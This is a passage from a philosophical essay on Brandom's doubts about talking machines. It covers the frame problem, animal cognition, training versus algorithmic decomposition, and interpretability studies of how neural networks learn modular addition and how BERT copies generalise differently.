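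Schaefer illustrates the last point with a match. If someone strikes a dry, well-made match, we infer that it lights. The inference fails if the match is in a strong electromagnetic field. It holds again if a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that keeps such fields out, surrounds the match, but not if the room has no oxygen. Most everyday inferences have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions, so almost any belief could affect almost any inference in the right circumstances. Philosophers call this *holism* about inference.

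A speaker therefore needs to know, more or less, which new information would undermine each of her beliefs. Brandom calls the information that would not undermine a belief its *range of counterfactual robustness*. Suppose a woman believes that a trip to the bakery on Monday would be wasted. She should keep this belief if she learns that it will rain on Monday, but not if she learns that the baker has changed his hours. Sometimes pieces of information undermine a belief only in combination. Learning that the bakery opens on public holidays gives her no reason to change her mind, and neither does learning that Monday is the king's birthday. But if she learns both and already believes that the king's birthday is a public holiday, she should reconsider.

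Brandom thinks that if a speaker could make these distinctions for each of her beliefs, an algorithm could do the rest of the updating. He doubts only that the ability to make them could come from simpler abilities that non-speakers have.

### Fridgeons and the frame problem

The distinctions are hard to make because speakers can always invent new properties. Fodor defined a *fridgeon* as any particle, at any time when his fridge is on. When the fridge switches on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, and every floor acquires the property of being made of fridgeons. In Brandom's own example, a death in a distant place can give him the new property of having the same eye colour as the oldest living inhabitant of Provo, Utah.

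We can make up as many such properties as we like. For example, 60 independent yes-or-no facts about faraway things, such as whether a particular fridge is on, can combine in 2⁶⁰ ways. Each combination defines a different property, which a particle has if it exists while that combination holds. A woman who checked a million of these properties every second would need more than 36,000 years to make sure that none affected her belief that the floor would hold her.

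Brandom argues that we can't just put all these silly properties on a list of things to ignore, because for any of them we can describe circumstances in which something important depends on it. Suppose a practical joker had wired a trapdoor to open when Fodor's fridge came on. Anyone standing on the trapdoor would have good reason to care whether the trapdoor was made of fridgeons. A speaker therefore has to be able to tell what to ignore for each inference separately, since a property that is irrelevant to one inference may be relevant to another.

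Brandom connects this with the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to represent actions in formal logic. Suppose a robot's program contains the axiom that painting a box red makes the box red. From this axiom alone, the program can't deduce that the box is still in the same place afterwards, or that the door is still open. With 50 possible actions and 200 facts, there are 10,000 action-fact pairs, and for nearly all of them the programmer would have to add an axiom saying that the action does not change the fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* (2004) describes the challenge as representing the effects of actions without listing a large number of obvious non-effects. A later edition reports that in this technical form the problem is "more-or-less solved".

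Philosophers took the name "frame problem" for a wider problem about relevance. According to *Frame Problem*, an encyclopedia entry, Drew McDermott and Hayes protested that issues such as Fodor's had no connection with the original problem. They had a point, but if the two are unconnected, technical solutions to the original problem do not answer Brandom. A programmer might tell a robot to assume that things stay as they are unless it has information that they have changed. This works well if she has chosen sensible predicates for the robot. If "is made of fridgeons" is among them, the floor really does change every time the fridge switches on, and the rule gives the robot no grounds for ignoring the change.

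Ordinary predicates also cause trouble. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, imagine writing rules for two colleagues, Alan and Beto, in a bar after work. Alan may invite Beto to have a beer. If Alan is going back to work, he shouldn't drink, and if he is going home to rest, he may. If Beto used to be an alcoholic, Alan should neither drink nor invite him to. When two rules conflict, the later one wins. But another rule is needed if the work waiting for Alan is easy, and another if Beto, who has not had a drink for two months, says he will happily have water while Alan has a beer. There seems to be no end to such cases.

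Choosing the right description of a situation is also difficult. Perini-Santos and Barth describe some friends who go to a restaurant on a birthday to eat prawn *moqueca*, a Brazilian stew, and find that it has run out. They should probably go somewhere else if the stew was to be the birthday present, but they can order another dish if the present was having the bill paid by the others. A program with separate rules for these two cases would first have to determine which one applied. A method that worked for every situation would have to consider all the possibilities, while one that relied on assumptions about the context would work only where those assumptions were true. Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that there is no algorithm for choosing how to frame a situation.

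This conclusion is too strong. Their argument counts against an algorithm that would always choose correctly, but people don't always choose correctly either. A friend who knew all about Beto's past might still offer him a beer without thinking. Brandom himself requires only abilities that are "fallible and incomplete", and Perini-Santos and Barth later allow that algorithms may guide us from one way of framing a situation to another, although we cannot specify those algorithms completely. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, Steven Pinker makes the related complaint that Fodor models human reasoning on what scientists have accomplished over thousands of years. Common sense achieves much less, so the gap between human thinking and computational models may be an illusion. A person could speak English well without ever suspecting that the moon affects the tides.

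Lowering the standard makes the problem easier but does not remove it. The woman in her kitchen may overlook a lot, but if she usually overlooked what mattered, she would hardly count as understanding what people told her.

### A lioness and a dog

Schaefer replies to Brandom that animals without language face a similar problem and cope with it. If so, a functionalist can treat whatever abilities they use to cope as primitive abilities in a decomposition of language use.

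Schaefer borrows from Mark Bickhard and Loren Terveen's work in cognitive science the idea that perceiving and acting are both ways of interacting with the environment. A lioness interacts with her surroundings when she turns her head and focuses her eyes, as well as when she moves a paw against the ground. Each interaction gives her feedback, and she learns which feedback indicates a good time for another interaction. Schaefer compares the link between the feedback and the next interaction to an inference. Like an inference, it has exceptions. Pouncing on a young mammal is often a good way to get food, but not when it is an elephant calf with its parents beside it. In principle, feedback from any interaction could affect whether any other was a good idea, so animals also have to deal with a kind of holism.

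This would not be much of a problem for them if they could attend to only a few things. Schaefer therefore distinguishes *bounded holism*, where there is a definite limit on what could be relevant to what, from *unbounded holism*, where there is none. Programmers often impose a limit to make their task manageable. Brandom's argument needs unbounded holism, which speakers encounter because they can keep forming new predicates. Schaefer argues that intelligent animals encounter it too, because they can combine simple interactions into complex ones and connect the feedback from any combination with that from any other. A pet dog can learn that it is not allowed on the bed, that nobody will punish it for being there while its owner is out, and that the slam of a certain kind of car door means its owner is back. It has to combine all three lessons to jump off the bed when it hears the door.

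Animals also ignore most things. A lioness stalking a young zebra does not consider whether to spin round three times, or whether it matters that the pebble next to her left paw is smaller than the zebra. Schaefer says that she could attend to such things, and that she would spin round if a circus captured her and she had to do it to get food. He sees no relevant difference between her and someone who never thinks about fridgeons until a philosophy course requires it.

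Schaefer thinks the problem seems worse for people than for lions because we expect people to have a principled reason for attending to some considerations rather than others. When we can't find one, it seems that they ought to attend to all of them. But pragmatic AI does not require the primitive abilities to follow justifiable principles. A speaker's surroundings, her conditioning and her biological and social interests may simply determine what she thinks about. In that case, she needs no special skill to ignore fridgeons, because she just doesn't attend to them. Schaefer does not claim to have explained why people attend to the things they do, which he calls a very difficult question.

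### How good is the analogy?

Schaefer is surely right that we do not ignore things by inspecting each one and setting it aside, since that would take as long as checking them all. The thought that the floor is made of fridgeons never occurs to the woman crossing her kitchen, so she does not dismiss it. Brandom's point that nobody can ignore what she is unable to attend to is therefore less important than he suggests. If ignoring fridgeons is just not thinking about them, then lionesses and stones ignore them as well as we do.

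But the comparison with a stone also suggests a reply Brandom could make. A competent speaker ignores fridgeons only *until they matter*. If someone tells her about the trapdoor, she needs to think about the fridge before she steps on the trapdoor. She therefore needs a way to bring relevant considerations to mind, which may be much harder than ignoring irrelevant ones.

The lioness would have to learn from experience that spinning brought her food, whereas the speaker learns about the trapdoor from one sentence, with no reward or repetition. The speaker can immediately combine this information with something she read years ago, and can draw conclusions about a trapdoor in a house she has never visited. When Schaefer says the lioness could attend to spinning, he means that she would after suitable training. In that sense, a baby could attend to fridgeons, because it could grow up and study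 philosophy. This sense of "could" is too weak to show that animals already face the speaker's problem.

Even in the circus, some considerations would remain out of the lioness's reach. Her trainer could teach her to spin only when Fodor's fridge was humming, but she would be responding to the hum, not to the fact that a floor on another continent was now made of fridgeons. If the oldest inhabitant of Provo dies and somebody's eyes acquire a new property as a result, the lioness has no feedback to learn from. Brandom says that creatures without language have no "semantic, cognitive, or practical access" to most properties of this sort. *Semantic access* is the ability to pick out and respond to what sentences and predicates mean, not only to their form. It lets a speaker think about a property that she can specify in words but cannot detect. Schaefer's animals can do and notice an open-ended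 variety of things, but he has not shown that they have semantic access.

He may not need to. He says only that the animals' problem is closely analogous to ours, and his reply to Brandom would succeed if the abilities animals use to cope with theirs also worked for ours. Some of them probably do. The dog thinks of its owner when it hears the car door because the two have gone together before, and hearing the fridge start up might similarly remind the woman of the trapdoor. Association helps less when she has to connect things she has never experienced together, such as the king's birthday and a wasted journey to the bakery.

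In those cases, language itself may contribute to the thinking. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers starts from the view that the mind is made up of *modules*, specialised systems that each deal with a limited subject. He suggests that sentences combine the outputs of different modules, that a creative sentence-generator supplies suppositions to consider, and that we choose between explanations by principles we already use to interpret what people say and decide whether to believe it. If Carruthers is right, the flexibility of human thought depends on language, and a lioness does not have the same flexibility to a lesser degree. This counts against Schaefer, but it gives Brandom only limited support, because Carruthers argues that such a system should be able to run with a manageable amount of computation. The system relies on producing and interpreting sentences, however, so a defender of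 pragmatic AI would still have to break those abilities down into non-linguistic ones.

### Does the ability have to be primitive?

Even if Brandom is right that only a language user can tell which of the properties she can describe are relevant to an inference, to refute pragmatic AI he must also show that no algorithm could build this ability from simpler ones. Schaefer says Brandom does not explain very clearly why this ability must be primitive. Schaefer suspects that Brandom thinks nothing could deal with holism unless its component abilities already could, but he does not pursue the matter.

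Brandom discusses this most fully in a footnote. He claims that even if we could build the capacity to form predicates such as "fridgeon" from non-linguistic abilities, we have no idea how to then build the ability to sort the relevant predicates from the irrelevant ones. He does not assume that the capacity to form such predicates has no substantive decomposition.

An ability that only speakers have may still have a substantive decomposition. A pupil doing long division has to carry each remainder over to the next step. Someone who can't divide can't do this, because she has no remainders to carry. Yet carrying them over takes only subtraction and bringing down the next digit. Complex abilities often bring new tasks with them, which we should not expect anyone to perform before she has the complex ability. So even if non-speakers can neither attend to fridgeons nor ignore them, the ability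 to do both might consist entirely of abilities that non-speakers have.

The fact that a speaker can form an unlimited number of predicates does not help Brandom either. The pupil who adds three digits at a time can do an unlimited number of sums. A very simple program could keep producing new predicates forever by taking any sentence *p* and writing "is a particle at a time when *p*". Judging which predicates are relevant is much harder, but their number does not show that a program could not do it.

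Brandom could still point out that nobody at the time knew how to provide the decomposition. This deserved some weight, because researchers in classical AI had spent decades trying to get programs to recognise what was relevant. But if there is "no reason at all to expect" a decomposition into abilities that non-speakers have, as he says, it follows only that defenders of pragmatic AI have not made their case. This gives little support to the claim that no such decomposition exists.

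A decomposition might exist even if nobody could find it by analysing language. Suppose a computer could simulate all the nerve cells of a human speaker accurately enough to converse as she would. Since Brandom accepts the Turing test, he would have to agree that the computer was talking. But everything it did would result from an algorithm that combined operations such as adding and comparing two numbers. A pocket calculator can perform these operations without being able to speak, so both conditions of pragmatic AI would be met. Perhaps no computer could simulate a brain accurately enough, but that depends on physics and how nerve cells work, and what Brandom says about fridgeons has no bearing on it.

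Brandom might object that such a decomposition would explain nothing. People do not speak by adding numbers, and we could not learn from a record of trillions of additions how a speaker recognises that the king's birthday matters to her plans. This objection is reasonable if we want to know what understanding consists in, but Brandom's two conditions do not require the decomposition to explain anything. If we added that as a third condition, his pessimism would be easier to share, but it would then be about whether we could explain a machine's use of language by decomposing it, and the machine might use language even if we could not.

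Brandom accepts that something that starts without language can acquire it. Human babies and our distant ancestors both started without it, so an argument that ruled this out would prove too much. He explains the change by training, which can take a creature from one set of abilities to another whether or not an algorithm links them.

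## Training as a route to language that need not be fixed in advance

Babies learn to talk through training, without being given a rule for combining things they can already do. Brandom calls this *elaboration by training*, and whether it works depends on what creatures of the learner's kind happen to be able to learn.

Perhaps people who can draw realistic portraits of horses can also learn to draw people, forge signatures and fold origami. We might attribute this to good hand-eye coordination. But it doesn't follow that some list of basic movements, with a rule for combining them, would produce a good likeness of a friend.

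Brandom thinks we have to accept elaboration by training in any case, because following an algorithm requires abilities the learner already has. A pupil can follow the instructions for long division only if she can already multiply and subtract. She may have learned to multiply by following a rule for repeated addition, but she can't have learned every ability by following rules for combining earlier ones.

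He finds the same idea in Wittgenstein's later work. People who used proper names for each other caught on to using them for rivers, and people who could talk about having gold in their teeth caught on to talking about having pains in their teeth. They extended the words in this way because they shared a training and a nervous system, though no rule required it. Creatures with different nervous systems might not have caught on.

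### From counting to adding

Brandom describes a course of training as a series of units, each with four steps. The trainer presents a stimulus, the learner responds, the trainer reacts to the response, and the learner then changes how she is disposed to respond in future. Suppose a teacher puts out a group of four beads and a group of three, and asks a boy how many there are altogether. He counts each group separately and says "three". The teacher pushes the groups together and counts aloud to seven. Next time, the boy carries on counting when he gets to the second group. People can also learn without a trainer. Someone who practises catching by throwing a ball against a wall can learn from seeing it land on the ground.

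According to Brandom, teachers have essentially solved the problem of getting children from counting to adding. All the pupils start with the same lesson and then take a test. Depending on the results, each pupil gets one of several second lessons, followed by another test, and so on. One who forgets to carry might get bundles of ten sticks to play with, while one who loses count might practise smaller sums. The pupils can differ widely in ability and experience as long as they can all count, and this sequence of lessons and tests eventually leads them all to add numbers of any length. No principle guarantees this result, but teachers have found that the method works in practice.

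The flowchart is a *pedagogic* algorithm, which the teacher follows. The rule the pupil follows when she adds is an *executive* algorithm. Either can exist without the other. Any programmer can make a computer subtract, yet Brandom reports that subtraction remains an essentially unsolved problem for teachers, and that mastery of fractions is a mystery to them. Conversely, an art teacher might have a series of exercises that reliably got people to draw recognisable faces, although neither he nor his students could state a rule for drawing one.

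When an algorithm builds one ability out of others, as in long division, we can list in advance what else the learner needs. Brandom thinks we have no idea how to write such a list for memorising the alphabet by repetition or learning to catch a ball. He says the abilities that make training work, where we know something about them, "vary wildly from case to case" and depend on accidents of biology, upbringing and society.

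### Realisers, routes and means

This variety is easy to confuse with multiple realisability. Three claims need to be kept apart:

- **Many realisers:** one ability can have different realisers, which is just multiple realisability.
- **Many routes:** different courses of training can lead to the same ability. One woman learns Portuguese at evening classes and another by moving to Lisbon.
- **Many means:** one course of training can work through different abilities in different learners. Two children recite the alphabet every morning, and one remembers it as a tune while the other pictures the chart on the wall.

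None of these claims implies either of the others. The two Coke machines realise the same states differently, but nobody trained them. The two children learn the alphabet by different means, but by the age of ten their brains might store it in the same way. The women who learned Portuguese might also end up with much the same thing in their heads.

Brandom's flowchart is mainly an example of many routes, because different pupils get different lessons. It supports many means only to the extent that pupils with different talents and histories benefit from the same lesson. Brandom says that the abilities depend on the learner's psychology and life history, so we should expect two people to use different abilities even when they are learning the same thing. His remark that the abilities vary from case to case would not show this by itself, since it might just mean that catching a ball takes different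 abilities from learning the alphabet.

Learning to speak is a better example than addition. Sighted babies can often work out what a word refers to by seeing what the speaker is looking at. Blind babies can't do this, but they hear much the same kind of talk and still learn to speak.

### Can we rule a machine out?

Brandom does not apply any of this to machines in his lecture, but his account provides most of an argument about them:

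1. Children come to speak through training, even if no algorithm could build speech from what they could do before.
2. One course of training can work through different abilities in different learners.
3. So a learner might acquire an ability by training even though it lacked the abilities through which that training works in others.
4. So a machine's lacking the abilities through which children learn to speak does not show that no training could bring it to speak.

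The familiar argument that a computer program can't learn words because it doesn't want anything rests on the assumption that nothing could learn words except as children do. Babies learn words while sharing attention with a parent, for instance, and wanting things that the parent can give them, but this doesn't show that there is no other way to learn them.

However, the inference from step 2 to step 3 is weaker than it looks. Although children differ, they might all share some ability that learning to speak requires and that machines lack. A blind baby can't see what her mother is looking at, but she can feel what her mother puts in her hands, and she cares whether her mother answers. Similarly, every pupil who takes the addition course can count, and the course wouldn't work for one who couldn't.

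"Might" in step 3 therefore has to mean "for all we know". We cannot infer whether an ability is necessary just from the fact that children use it or that they differ in other ways. A critic can still exclude machines by naming an ability that machines lack and showing why every learner needs it.

Even if no critic succeeds, it doesn't follow that any machine will learn to speak. Brandom thinks we can in principle work out by reasoning alone whether an algorithm could build one well-defined ability from others. But only experience can show whether a given regimen will produce an ability in a particular kind of creature in a particular context. A puppy raised in the same house as a baby hears the same conversations but never learns to talk. We know this from experience with a great many dogs, and steps 1 to 4 would have given us no reason to expect it.

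We also have to be careful about what we infer when training fails. Brandom ends his lecture by asking what to think when some pupils don't learn. We could conclude that they are less able than the others, or that the school hasn't yet found the right lessons for them, since a different regimen might have ranked the same pupils differently. He thinks the second attitude is most defensible in a modest form, which is that if we have no complete method for teaching a skill, we have no right to assume that this is because none is possible.

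This also applies to machines. If a network fails to learn something from one kind of training, the training may be to blame. But the more varied the failed attempts, the better the evidence that the learner is the problem, and for dogs that evidence is very good.

### Negarestani's defence of artificial minds

The philosopher Reza Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, draws on Brandom to defend artificial rational agents. He says rational agency is not "personal, individual, or necessarily biological". On his view, we become rational agents when we treat norms as binding on us and can revise them. This account, like the definition of a valve, specifies no material. In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, he describes artificial general intelligence as an artificial agent, or a system of agents, with at least a human's theoretical and practical abilities.

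His fullest argument that such a thing is possible is in "Revolution Backwards", his chapter in Pasquinelli's collection *Alleys of Your Mind*. He starts from the idea that the mind is what it does. To explain a mind, we separate its activities, work out the role of each and find the conditions that realise it. What looked like one activity may turn out to be several. Anyone who completed this work would also have "a blueprint for realization", because the conditions that explain how a mind works are the ones a builder would have to meet. If a function has a computational description, a machine or a group of interacting machines could in principle perform it.

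Negarestani argues against the "mind-preservationist", who denies that anything made of different material could have a mind. If the preservationist admits that he doesn't know what makes something a mind, Negarestani argues, he should be agnostic about whether a future machine could have one. If he insists that no machine ever could, he is treating his own ignorance as a fact about minds. Negarestani thinks the preservationist can defend this only by claiming that the mind has some feature that nobody could ever describe, which amounts to mysticism.

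He is right that not knowing how minds work is no reason to deny that machines could have them, though it is also no reason to say that they could. But there are positions other than agnosticism and mysticism. A functionalist who thinks that only living cells work fast enough is neither an agnostic nor a mystic. Nor is Brandom, who can describe the difficulty he sees in belief updating and finds nothing ineffable about speech.

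The "blueprint" also makes Negarestani's approach different from training, which may succeed without a prior plan of what to build. But when he discusses language, he describes something closer to training. He thinks classical artificial intelligence neglected the social side of thinking. We acquire the ability to mean complicated things through dialogue, in which each speaker's move depends on the other's. A standard Turing machine takes no input from its surroundings while it computes, and he suspects that a model of dialogue needs a different notion of computation, with interaction built in. He doesn't provide the algorithms. He says we should first find out what a group of agents, "be they animals or artifacts", must do to count as talking to each other.

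In a note to his essay "What Is Philosophy?", published by e-flux, Negarestani distinguishes *simulation*, which imitates some of a system's observable behaviour by other means, from *emulation*, which copies its inner workings, and *re-enactment*, which reconstructs the conditions under which the system develops through interaction with its surroundings. By these definitions, a programmer who wrote rules for producing plausible conversation would be simulating a speaker, and one who copied a speaker's brain cell by cell would be emulating her. Raising a machine among people who talked to it would be closer to re-enactment, and its designers would not need to know how the brain handles language.

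In "Revolution Backwards" Negarestani adds that a function changes when something performs it in new surroundings, so building minds into machines will alter what we mean by "mind". This is awkward for his view, because if the function changes too much, the machine will have a different ability rather than ours in another material.

Roden, in *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, would not mind that result. He criticises Brandom, and Negarestani in passing, for being too attached to human beings as the model of agency. On a *bounded* view of the future, any agent that technology produces must meet the conditions that human agents meet. On the *unbounded* view, which Roden defends, we can find out what such agents are like only by making or becoming them.

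Roden's view is harder to apply to language. We can leave open how a machine might learn to speak, but we need some idea of what speaking is to know whether it has learned. If the machine ended up doing something valuable and utterly strange, in which nothing it produced was a reason for anything else, it might still be an agent on Roden's view, but it would not show that a machine can talk.

### Training a network

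Perini-Santos and Barth compare Brandom's elaboration by training with the training of neural networks. In both, a system acquires an ability without anyone writing down the rules. A network can detect patterns across very many variables, even when each connection is slight, as when one feature makes another 1.3 per cent more likely. If it were trained on enough stories about colleagues in bars, a network might cope with more versions of Alan and Beto's evening than any programmer would think of.

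The four-step unit fits this kind of training fairly well. When a language model learns to predict text, the passage is the stimulus, the prediction is the response, the error takes the place of the trainer's response, and the new weights are the changed dispositions. But a pupil normally sees the effect of her answer, whereas the text continues the same way whatever the model predicts. Later training, in which people rank the model's answers, is more like a lesson.

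Perini-Santos and Barth also use the comparison to criticise Brandom, who they think wrongly treats training and algorithmic elaboration as two forms of one relation. The algorithm for long division lets us describe in simpler terms what someone does when she divides, and Brandom's wider project depends on such descriptions. Training someone who draws horses to draw people gives her a second ability, but it doesn't help us describe either one. If Alan learned by training when to offer Beto a beer, we could explain how he learned this and still be unable to state what he knows.

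They do not claim that networks have overcome the frame problem. Some image classifiers, for example, learned to recognise elephants by their skin texture and could miss one visible only in outline. This shows how training can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about systems trained on other material for other tasks. If Brandom is right that only experience can show what training will achieve, we have to examine those systems separately.

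### Does a trained network run an algorithm after all?

The comparison with neural networks raises a difficulty for Brandom. Training was supposed to be a way of acquiring language that did not require an algorithmic decomposition. But a network on a digital computer does everything by arithmetic, during and after training.

A single unit might receive the numbers 2 and 3 from other units, through connections that training has given the weights 0.5 and −1. If training has also given the unit a constant of 4, it computes (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 3) + 4, which is 2, and passes this on. If the total had been negative, it would have passed on 0. Some units apply more complicated functions, but the computer works these out by arithmetic too. Choosing one token may take many billions of such steps, any one of which Brandom's pupil could do with a pencil.

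Suppose a network of this kind learns to speak. Its program and weights together form an algorithm that combines arithmetical operations into speaking. As with the computer simulation of a speaker's brain, speaking would then have a substantive decomposition, and pragmatic AI would be true.

If speaking instead has no such decomposition, no digital network will ever speak, however anyone trains it, because training always produces another arithmetical program. So it seems that training either produces the kind of algorithm that Brandom doubted was possible or does not produce speech.

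Engineers can copy a trained network's weights onto a second computer that has had no training, and the copy will converse just as the original does. If Brandom applies the Turing test consistently, he has to say that both speak or that neither does. It therefore doesn't help to say that training gives a machine something its program does not include.

Perini-Santos and Barth come close to stating this difficulty but draw a different conclusion. They argue that we cannot break down a network's final abilities into those it exercised during training, because the same training procedure produces different abilities when applied to different bodies of text. Their premise is true, but it shows only that different text leads to different weights. Multiplication and subtraction can likewise be combined to do long division or to work out a customer's change, and both tasks are still algorithmic.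 They add that nobody can discover a network's algorithms just by inspecting its weights. This is right in the sense that the weights do not give us a description we can understand. But the weights and the program still specify every step of the calculation, and a decomposition does not have to be one we understand.

Brandom could reply that a training procedure is a pedagogic algorithm, and that a method for teaching an ability is not a decomposition of it. This would be a good answer to someone who argued that a network's abilities must be algorithmic because an algorithm trained it. But the difficulty concerns the trained network's executive algorithm, the one it runs when it answers a question.

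He could also say that nobody could state this algorithm before training, whereas we can state the one for long division in advance. But it doesn't matter when anyone finds the algorithm, because long division had a decomposition before anybody had thought of the method.

A better reply starts from his example of wiggling a finger. A physiologist could describe a long sequence of events in the nerves and muscles of his forearm, but those events are not things he does. Similarly, the computer's chips do the multiplications, and the speaker, if there is one, may not. A network could even be bad at multiplication when asked to multiply, although its chips never made a mistake. So a machine might speak without doing so by exercising simpler abilities *of its own*.

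This would preserve an interesting claim about how a speaker's abilities are related, but not Brandom's doubts about talking computers. He defines classical AI-functionalism as the claim that there is a program that would enable anything running it to pass the Turing test. If a trained network could pass the test, however long the conversation, it would be running such a program, whether we credited the multiplications to the speaker or to the chips.

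The simplest course for Brandom would be to accept this and say that if a digital network learns to speak, he was wrong about decomposition but right about training. Training would then be a way to find an algorithm that nobody could have worked out by thinking about language. This would not weaken the argument that we can't rule a machine out merely because it lacks the abilities through which children learn. But that argument does not work against someone who can show that language has no algorithmic decomposition at all, since they could exclude every digital machine regardless of its training. Brandom's argument from belief updating does not show that language has no such decomposition.

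## How the same training produces different mechanisms

Researchers can read every number inside a trained network, but they can't follow every nerve cell in a child who is learning to add. Networks are therefore good for testing Brandom's idea that the same course of training can work through different abilities in different learners. Researchers have studied *modular addition*, or addition on a clock face, more closely than any other task. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 7 is 3, because 15 is 3 more than 12.

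### Two ways to add on a clock

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods a network might use. Both start by giving each number a point on a circle. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so 0 is at 0 degrees, 7 is at 210 and 8 is at 240.

The *Clock* method adds the angles. For 8 + 7, the sum is 240 + 210 = 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees. The number at 90 degrees is 3.

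The *Pizza* method averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 7 is at 225 degrees, just inside the circle. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 3 has its midpoint somewhere on the line through the centre that runs from 45 degrees to 225 degrees. Each of the other 11 answers has a line of its own, so a network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. Here are some examples, for a circle of radius 1:

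| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 | 240° and 210° | 225° | 0.97 | 3 |
| 0 + 3 | 0° and 90° | 45° | 0.71 | 3 |
| 10 + 5 | 300° and 150° | 225° | 0.26 | 3 |
| 8 + 2 | 240° and 60° | none | 0 | 10 |
| 7 + 1 | 210° and 30° | none | 0 | 8 |

The last two rows show the method's weakness. When two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is its centre. All the lines pass through the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish 8 + 2 from 7 + 1.

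The same weakness appears in the scores. A network gives each possible answer *c* a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. If θ is the angle between one number and the next, the scores for *a* + *b* are:

> Clock: cos θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)
>
> Pizza: |cos θ(*a* − *b*)/2| × cos θ(*a* + *b* − *c*)

For 10 + 5, the Clock method gives 3 a score of 1 and the runners-up, 2 and 4, scores of 0.87. The Pizza method multiplies all these scores by 0.26, which reduces 3's lead from 0.13 to 0.03. A network can compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. One Pizza network got 32.8 per cent of its sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with a single circle, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

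The methods also need different operations. To add angles, a network has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can do this with *attention*, which sets how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. The Pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, and two units that turn negative totals into 0 can together compute an absolute value.

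### What the networks did

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while another had its attention fixed so that both numbers always counted equally. Both learned to add perfectly. When the researchers isolated the circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. In the network with ordinary attention, the score for the right answer depended much less on how far apart the two numbers were, as expected from the Clock method.

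Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. Most networks with little attention learned the Pizza method, while most with a lot learned the Clock, and the change between them was fairly sharp. Wider networks needed more attention to switch to the Clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others put them along lines or more complicated curves, which they left to analyse later.

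All these networks practised the same kind of sum, but they differed as learners, more like sighted and blind babies than like twins in the same classroom. If Zhong and colleagues are right about them, this makes them a better example of Brandom's point. Someone who had studied only the network with ordinary attention might have concluded that a network had to be able to multiply in this way before it could learn to add, but the fixed-attention network would have disproved that.

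### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that study's main finding in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded two of the original networks, one of each supposed type, and examined all the units that used the same circle as a group, rather than singly. In both networks, the activity of a group formed a flat disc, the pattern we would get by adding the two points as the Pizza method does. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which sums made each unit respond most strongly. The results were almost the same for fixed and ordinary attention. They conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

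If the later study is right, the network that could multiply did not use that ability, and the two networks did not learn by different means. Zhong and colleagues relied largely on the final scores and on how those scores responded to small changes in the inputs, so they had less direct evidence about the steps in between. The later study examined those steps in far more networks, including two of the originals, and is more convincing on this point.

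Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did find one clear difference. In some networks, which received the points for the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which preserves the positions of both numbers. They still regard this as the same kind of solution, because a simple projection turns the torus into the disc.

Much the same team had already proposed a more general description. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all the known solutions are rough versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 + 7 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 3, so 8 + 7 is 3 modulo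 12. On their account, each group of units in a network similarly narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number that all these sets share. The number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so a handful is enough for 59. McCracken and colleagues compare the Clock and the Pizza to two versions of a search program, one written with a linked list and the other with a queue.

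Whether this is one method or two therefore depends partly on how finely we describe it, as Bechtel and Mundale said of brains, and partly on whether a network has a single correct description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different *circuits*, or parts of a network, reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms matched the internal states of one network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. So when two teams attribute different algorithms to two networks, the networks may still have the same mechanism.

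### A hundred copies of BERT

Every sum modulo 59 has one right answer, and a network can train on a large share of them. When a network learns language, its mistakes can more easily go unnoticed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The copies all started with the same BERT weights and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top that produced the judgements.

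On new examples from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, the copies' scores ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 per cent, with an average of 19. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. A copy that scored 0 labelled every swapped sentence as implied by the original. It behaved as if a sentence implied anything one could make by rearranging its words. This rule works well on ordinary examples because sentences that share most of their words usually agree.

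Even the best copy was only a little better than guessing, and none got more than 4 per cent right when tested on whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". So none of them could reliably tell who did what to whom. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better copies seem to have used features of syntax, while the worse ones treated a sentence almost as a bag of words. It also reports a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the error landscape. Roughly speaking, gradually changing the weights of a copy in one group into those of a copy in the other would make it worse at the task along the way.

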